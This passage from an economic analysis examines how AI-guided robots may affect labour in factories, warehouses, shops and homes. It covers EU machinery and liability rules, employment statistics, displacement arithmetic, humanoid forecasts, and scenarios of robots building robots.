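The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent assessment for six categories of higher-risk equipment. One category is safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A machine-learning system that detects people and stops a robot arm could fall into this category.

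*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm machinery association CEMA, reports that autonomous mobile machines will need a defined work area, which the maker can secure with physical borders or obstacle detection. The rules also provide for a supervisor who receives alerts from the robot and can stop or restart it. A warehouse already has borders and staff who could take on this role. A household has neither, though the robot's maker could supply a remote supervisor and add the wages to the price.

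A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the technical rules for AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. This should spare manufacturers from assessing the same machine twice. Further requirements for AI, on matters such as risk management and human oversight, must apply from 2 August 2028.

The EU rules will cover only AI that performs a safety function or could endanger people if it failed, in machines already subject to independent assessment rules. AI that only improves performance or convenience is exempt, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), an official analysis for Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies. The British government expects few current machines to be covered.

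In a factory, a neural network can often choose a robot's grip while a separate, conventional scanner protects people. This separation is harder in a household robot if the same network chooses its movements and keeps it from hitting anyone, as in Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until detailed standards exist, manufacturers' risk assessments must still reflect current technical knowledge.

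Compensation rules change sooner. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they are later substantially modified or updated, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, so any robots it sells in the EU should fall under the directive.

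The directive treats software as a product and takes into account that a machine may keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that controls a robot's updates can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one that safety requires. It can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption, or show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

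These rules protect people in both factories and homes, but not all property. A family can claim for a television that a defective robot knocks over, but a warehouse company can't claim for crushed stock under the directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes. The company has to rely on its contract, insurance or other law instead, and it can negotiate with the robot's maker about who pays.

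Injuries could add noticeably to the cost of a slow robot. Suppose a household robot injures someone once every 100,000 running hours, at an average cost of $100,000. That adds $1 to each running hour, or $4 to the work a person does in an hour, because the robot works at a quarter of human speed. To show with 95% confidence that injuries are no more frequent than this, the maker would need about 300,000 running hours without one. Sixty robots could record those hours in a year in warehouses, but it would take about 430 in homes, where each robot would run for fewer hours. The warehouse hours would be poor evidence of safety around small children, though.

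### Comparing the cases

The table lists uses of robots in approximate order from best established to least proven. The entries are rough judgements based on each case's record.

Ocado's British centres and the ones Kroger closed differ mainly in how heavily they are used. Waymo and 1X both have little control over the surroundings their robots work in, but the robots differ in how much they touch objects, how heavily they are used and how much human help they get.

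Robots can be used where errors are costly, as welding arms and driverless taxis show. But no company has yet shown that a robot can profitably handle a wide variety of objects in a place nobody has prepared for it. A general-purpose household robot would have to do that, and with fewer hours of work in which to earn back its cost.

| Case | Control of surroundings | Contact with objects | Utilisation | Human help | Cost of an error |
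|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a car plant | Very high | Identical parts in fixed positions | High | Low | High: can stop the line |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Low | Very little | Low, but the robot is cheap | Low | Very low |
| Amazon's carts | Very high | Standard shelves | High | Low | Low |
| Stretch unloading trailers | Medium | Boxes of different sizes | Not published | An employee moves it into place | Low |
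| Ocado's British centres | Very high | Standard bins, some groceries | High | People still do much of the picking | Low |
| Kroger's closed centres | Very high | Standard bins, probably few groceries | Low | People probably did most of the picking | Low |
| Waymo's taxis | Low, apart from maps and choice of roads | None intended | High, with many empty miles | Low | Very high |
| Amazon's Vulcan | High | Mixed goods on crowded shelves | High by design | Medium | Usually low |
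| FamilyMart's drinks robot | High behind the fridge | Bottles and cans | Limited by drink sales | Low per item, but staff keep watch | Low |
| Digit at GXO | High | Standard crates | Not published | Not published | Medium: the robot can fall |
| 1X's NEO in a home | Low | Almost anything | Low | High for unfamiliar chores | Potentially high: people are close by |

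## How much labour each setting holds

Most physical jobs in the United States are outside factories and warehouses, which is the main objection to the claim that AI will change physical labour more inside them. But robots can currently do much less of the work in open settings such as homes and shops, so the claim depends on how much more of that work they become able to do.

### Jobs by setting

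The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts about 155 million employees in the United States in May 2025. The table shows the main groups whose work robots have begun to attempt:

| Work | Jobs (millions) | Average hourly pay | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory production | 8.6 | $24.81 | Controlled |
| Moving goods by hand | 6.8 | $19.44 | Both |
| Preparing and serving food | 13.7 | $17.86 | Mostly open |
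| Retail sales | 7.7 | $17.46 | Open |
| Driving motor vehicles | 4.4 | $25.47 | Open |
| Home health and personal care | 4.3 | $17.36 | Open |
| Cleaning buildings | 3.1 | $18.43 | Open |

The people who move goods by hand include 2.8 million stockers and order fillers, who work in both shops and warehouses, so the whole group cannot be counted as warehouse labour. A rough count of jobs in controlled settings instead adds the 1.84 million employees of the warehousing and storage industry to the production workers, for a total of 10.4 million. The warehousing figure is for October 2026 and comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The last five rows of the table add up to 33.1 million jobs, 3.2 times as many.

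Part-time work makes the difference in labour smaller than the difference in jobs. Manufacturing employees average 40.5 hours a week. If warehouse staff work the same hours and the 33.1 million workers in open settings average 30, open settings hold about 2.4 times as much labour as controlled ones. Restaurant kitchens are counted as open, but they resemble controlled settings because customers don't enter them and the owner chooses the layout. Counting the 3.5 million cooks and food preparation workers as controlled would lower the ratio of jobs from 3.2 to 2.1.

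The survey leaves out self-employed people, most farm workers and anyone a family employs directly, such as a nanny. It counts only 41,050 taxi drivers because most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed. The table also omits the 6.4 million people in construction and mining, many of whom work on sites that change from day to day.

Factories employ a larger share of workers in China than in the United States. The robot density figures for 2024 imply that China had about 120 million manufacturing workers, nearly ten times as many as the United States. That is about one in six Chinese workers, compared with one in twelve American employees. The claim that factories and warehouses hold more labour than homes and shops is therefore more likely to be true in China.

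Higher pay also makes factories a better market for robots. A robot that does an hour of human work for $20 would cost less than an average production worker but more than a fast-food worker, who earns an average of $15.46 an hour before benefits.

### How much automation would match the factories?

A simple formula gives the number of jobs that robots remove in a setting:

net jobs lost = (J × s × a) − G

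J is the number of jobs, s is the share of working hours that robots can do, and a is the share of jobs at employers that adopt them. G is the number of jobs added because output becomes cheaper. No reliable measurements of s exist for whole industries, so the values below are illustrative.

Suppose robots can do 40% of the remaining work in factories and warehouses, and employers with half the jobs adopt them. They displace 2.1 million of the 10.4 million workers, before counting any new jobs. Shops, restaurants and home care have 25.7 million jobs between them. The table shows how many of their employers would have to adopt robots to displace as much labour:

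| Share of hours robots can do in shops, restaurants and care | Adoption needed, counting jobs | Adoption needed, counting hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible (162%) | Impossible (219%) |
| 10% | 81% | Impossible (109%) |
| 20% | 41% | 55% |
| 40% | 20% | 27% |

The last column assumes a 30-hour week in open settings. If robots can do only 10% of the hours there, they can't match the factories even if every employer buys them. At 20%, a little over half of employers would be enough.

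Existing machines differ widely in the share of work they save. FamilyMart's drinks robot might save about 2% of staff time in a convenience store, while Sweetgreen's salad machine saved about a quarter of the wage bill. If machines could do a quarter of the work in every American restaurant, about 82% of restaurants would have to adopt them to match the factory example, without counting any savings in shops or care. Sweetgreen's machine suits a chain that sells bowls of measured ingredients, so a steakhouse might not save as much.

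The 40% assumed for factories may also be too high. Scripted robots have already taken much of the easiest work, and the remaining jobs are often those that earlier machines could not do. If AI-guided robots can do only 15% of the remaining hours, and half the employers adopt them, they would displace about 780,000 workers. They would displace as many in shops, restaurants and care if they could do 20% of the hours there and 21% of employers adopted them. The size claim therefore depends on how much work earlier automation has left in factories.

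Displacement is harder in small workplaces than the formula suggests. A factory with 500 employees that automates 10% of its hours can run with 50 fewer people. A café with five employees that does the same saves half of one job, probably a few minutes at a time through the day. The owner may still need somebody at the counter and will cut fewer hours than the robot saves.

### Jobs that cheaper output adds

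The last term in the formula, G, depends on how far prices fall and how much more people then buy. In the next table, robots take over 200 of every 1,000 jobs in each business and cost half as much as the workers did. The business passes the whole saving on to its customers. The labour shares and the customers' responses are illustrative:

| Business | Labour's share of costs | Fall in price | Rise in sales | Jobs added | Net jobs lost |
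|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting factory | 15% | 1.5% | 6% | 48 | 152 |
| Restaurant | 30% | 3% | 3% | 24 | 176 |
| Home care agency | 70% | 7% | 10.5% | 84 | 116 |

A factory that exports can win many orders with a small price cut, as German and Japanese manufacturers may have done. A restaurant gains less because people don't eat many more meals out when the price falls by 3%. Demand for care could rise more, since wages make up most of its cost and some families go without help they can't afford. But sales would have to rise by 25% to restore all 200 jobs, far more than they do in any of these businesses. People may also spend the money they save elsewhere, creating jobs that the table leaves out.

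Demand can also grow for other reasons. American home health care services added 11,000 jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A robot in a growing industry may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant.

Total employment doesn't yet show displacement in factories or warehouses either. Manufacturing gained about 78,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, and employment in warehousing and storage stayed at 1.84 million. But companies may be using robots to avoid hiring, as Amazon plans to do.

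### Unpaid work at home

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These activities include gardening, repairs and household paperwork as well as cooking and cleaning. Across about 276 million people, that comes to 550 million hours a day, equivalent to 96 million full-time jobs.

Employed people averaged 5.02 hours of paid work a day, counting days off. With 163.6 million people employed, that is about 820 million hours a day. Housework therefore takes roughly two-thirds as much time as all paid work, and many times as much as factory production.

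Looking after other members of the household adds about half an hour a day, averaged over everyone. On an average day, 19% of men did some of this work and spent 1.9 hours on it, while 25% of women did some and spent 2.5 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026).

Lulu Shi and other researchers asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much domestic work machines could take over. On average, the experts forecast that within ten years machines could take over 39% of the time people spent on domestic tasks (University of Oxford, 2023). They expected machines to take over 44% of housework but only 28% of care.

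If machines took over 44% of the American total, they would free about 53 minutes a day for each person. That time is equivalent to 42 million full-time jobs, about 20 times the displacement in the factory example.

However, this forecast covers automation in general, not just robots. The experts expected time spent on grocery shopping to fall the most, by nearly 60%. A customer can save that time by ordering online, without owning a robot. Somebody then has to pick and deliver the groceries, so part of the unpaid work becomes a paid job, as it did at Kroger.

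Cooking, cleaning and tidying are a better test of household robots, and robots would have to improve at them very quickly to meet the forecast. More than three of the ten years have passed, and Figure's robots still fail at 44% of a few simple chores in unfamiliar homes. The survey is good evidence that experts thought housework could be automated, but not of when families will own machines that do it.

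### Did appliances free women for paid work?

Washing machines and vacuum cleaners are the closest historical comparison. In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argue that household appliances helped bring married women into paid work. They cite a 1940s test in which a farmer's wife took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electrical equipment.

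In one economic model, households choose whether to buy appliances and whether the wife takes a job. As appliances become cheaper, more families buy them and more wives work. In the model, this accounts for more than half of the rise in married women's employment during the twentieth century.

Valerie Ramey reached a different conclusion about hours in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), finding that the average time per person spent on housework and family care rose slightly between 1900 and 2005. She combined old time-use studies and adjusted them to represent the whole population. Women aged 25 to 54 did only about six fewer hours of this work a week in 1965 than in 1900. They cut another 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2005, while men of the same age added 13 between 1900 and 2005.

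People can use a labour-saving machine to do more of the task. A family with a washing machine may change its clothes more often, and a richer family may want a larger home. Wealthier households also lost their servants, so some work moved from paid staff to family members.

Ramey's figures count against a simple version of Greenwood's argument. Most American homes already had refrigerators and washing machines by 1965, but the larger fall in women's housework came afterwards. Better wages, contraception and changing attitudes to married women's employment are other possible explanations. Appliances may still have been necessary, because a mother with a full-time job could hardly have spent a day each week on laundry. Greenwood's model shows only that appliances could have had a large effect.

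Household robots could affect the labour market in the same way, by increasing the number of people who want paid work. If Americans gained the 53 minutes a day in the earlier example and spent a tenth of it on paid jobs, they would supply an extra 24 million hours of labour a day, twice as many as robots displace in the factory example. This could hold down wages in occupations that robots never enter. If families respond as they did in Ramey's history, they will instead want cleaner rooms and more elaborate meals.

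Household robots would probably free more of women's time than men's. Women spent 2.38 hours a day on household activities in 2025, compared with men's 1.58, according to Women In Academia Report's *Federal Report Reveals Significant Gender Differences in How Americans Spend Their Day*. But many more women have jobs now than in 1900, so household robots could free fewer people to join the workforce than washing machines did.

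### Two forecasts for humanoids

Two American banks disagree about where most humanoid robots will work. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts about one billion by 2050, with roughly 930 million in industrial and commercial use and 80 million in homes. The Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts three billion by 2060, with 62% in homes, although it forecasts that industry and services will adopt them first.

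Bank of America and Morgan Stanley differ mainly over how many robots will be in homes. Bank of America expects about 1.86 billion there, 23 times as many as Morgan Stanley. It expects the other 38% of its three billion robots, or 1.14 billion, to be in workplaces, only 23% more than Morgan Stanley forecasts for a date ten years earlier.

Ten more years of growth explain part of this, but the banks also make different assumptions about prices and demand. Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid to cost $50,000 in rich countries in 2050 and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. At those prices, it expects a third of American households with incomes above $200,000 to own one, but only 3% of those earning $50,000 to $75,000. About 10% of all American households would have one, or 15 million in all.

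Bank of America assumes about 0.7 humanoids per household worldwide, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. At that rate, 150 million American households would own about 105 million humanoids. The bank estimates that the hardware for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and expects that to fall below $17,000 by 2030. It treats humanoids more like cars, which families with ordinary incomes buy, than like luxuries.

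Recent prices favour Bank of America's assumption. In May 2026 Morgan Stanley put the average price of a robot from the Chinese company Unitree at about $25,000, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). That is half what Morgan Stanley had expected a humanoid to cost in rich countries in 2050. It raised its estimate of the market's value from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion but kept its forecast of one billion robots. But few families will buy a cheap robot that can't do the housework, and Unitree's prices aren't evidence that its robots can.

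Neither forecast directly compares controlled settings with open ones. Morgan Stanley's industrial and commercial category could include robots in hotels and shops as well as factories. Bank of America separates industry from services, but services can include both kinds of setting. Even if Morgan Stanley is right that 90% of humanoids will be outside homes, most of them could work among the public.

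Counting robots also gives too much weight to homes. Bank of America assumes that one humanoid can replace 2.5 workers in industry or 1.5 in services, Outlook Business reports. If each workplace robot replaces 1.5 people working 40 hours a week, it does 60 hours of human work a week. A household robot that does two hours of human work a day does 14. On those assumptions, the 1.14 billion workplace robots would do about 68 billion hours a week and the 1.86 billion household robots about 26 billion. Workplaces would account for nearly three-quarters of the labour, even though most of the robots would be in homes.

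The forecast is extreme. If each robot did the work of 1.5 people, 1.14 billion robots could do the work of 1.7 billion people, about half of everyone now employed in the world. Either output would grow enormously, many people would lose their jobs, or the robots would do much less work than the bank assumes.

Bank of America's forecast of three billion robots starts with 90,000 sales in 2026. Counterpoint Research counted about 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, so another 52,000 would have to ship in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. A Chinese industry body's higher count makes the 90,000 look more achievable. The later forecasts are much harder to reach. The bank's yearly sales forecasts add up to about 29 million robots by the end of 2035, but it expects 300 million in use by 2040. To get there, sales would have to grow by about 63% a year for another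 five years, to around 115 million a year, more than the number of cars the world now makes in a year.

Fortune (2026) points out that no forecast can fully account for the technical, regulatory and economic obstacles. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley's analysts also warned of excess capacity. These forecasts help identify which assumptions matter, but they are weak evidence of how many robots there will be.

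### Screen work

Some researchers expect AI to change labour most by doing work on screens. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that cognitive tasks will be easier to automate than physical ones. Important fields such as AI research involve a narrower range of tasks, and documents and computer records provide far more training data. Software also avoids the friction, breakages and awkward objects that cause problems for robots. Once a company has trained a capable AI model, it can run millions of copies, but building millions of robots would take years.

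Job counts support this view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 17.8 million Americans in office and administrative support alone, 70% more than the rough count for factories and warehouses. If AI could do 20% of that work and 59% of employers adopted it, it would displace as many people as in the factory example. Managers, accountants, programmers and other professionals would add many more.

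People who lose office jobs may look for work in shops, restaurants and care, where they would hold down wages and so give employers less reason to buy robots. Davidson and Hadshar think such moves could easily double the number of manual workers. The effect on wages would influence, but not settle, which physical setting robots change more.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect AI to change physical work before robots take it over. Workers could carry phones or wear sensors that let an AI system watch them work and advise them. The system could also reorganise a whole factory or coordinate a large building project. They estimate that better individual performance would double physical output, better management would triple it and the extra workers would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold.

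The tenfold estimate is probably too high for many open settings. The threefold gain from management comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and that gap partly reflects better equipment or products. Even with perfect instructions, a waiter can serve only the customers who come in. But an AI adviser needs no fence, fixture or robotic hand, so it could reach a restaurant kitchen as easily as a warehouse. It could change how people work in open settings well before robots replace them there.

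### When robots build robots

Davidson and Hadshar then describe a stage in which robots build more robots with little human labour. If factories can make all their own machines and AI directs them, each generation of robots can help build a larger next generation. This could shorten the time between robots becoming common in factories and in homes.

The number of robots in the world recently took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with present physical technology and abundant AI labour, self-replicating factories could initially double it in about one year. They expect robots to get cheaper with experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

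If homes need 100 times as many robots as factories do, making that many takes 6.6 doublings, or about 40 years at the recent pace. At one doubling a year, it takes 6.6 years. If growth starts at that rate and the rate doubles after every three doublings, it takes about 4.7 years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gets a similar speed with a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from official American tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they use, assumes that robots and AI can replace all the workers, and calculates how fast such an economy could reproduce itself. In his model, output doubles about once a year, or in less than two years after allowing for construction delays.

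Factories would still come first in this scenario, perhaps by a wider margin than now. The owners of the first self-replicating robots would have a strong reason to use them to make more robots. Binder expects the fastest-growing economy to have an overwhelmingly industrial workforce of robotic arms, excavators, cranes and machines on mobile bases. That economy's growth would not depend on whether AI can replace babysitters. But if companies reinvested half their output, the goods and services available to people would still double every 20 months, and could include robots that cook, clean and drive.

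Human employment in factories might even rise at first. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and idle factories would reopen to meet the demand. The United States could have both more factory workers and far more factory robots while the investment boom lasted.

Both arguments depend on AI being able to do nearly all human cognitive work, and Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to that. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and take their learning rates mainly from other industries. The estimates show how quickly robots could spread if AI reached that level, but they are little help in predicting when the process might begin.

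Binder's case for homes also depends on robot bodies being good enough. He argues that hardware is not the main obstacle, since a skilled controller can do a lot with simple hands. People have farmed and welded with artificial hands made of two metal hooks that had no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s.

In a 2025 test, 1X's NEO was far too slow at loading a dishwasher even with a human operator in control, so a more capable AI controller alone would not have made it fast enough. AI would also have to help engineers design better hands, motors and sensors, and Davidson and Hadshar expect it to speed up that kind of work.
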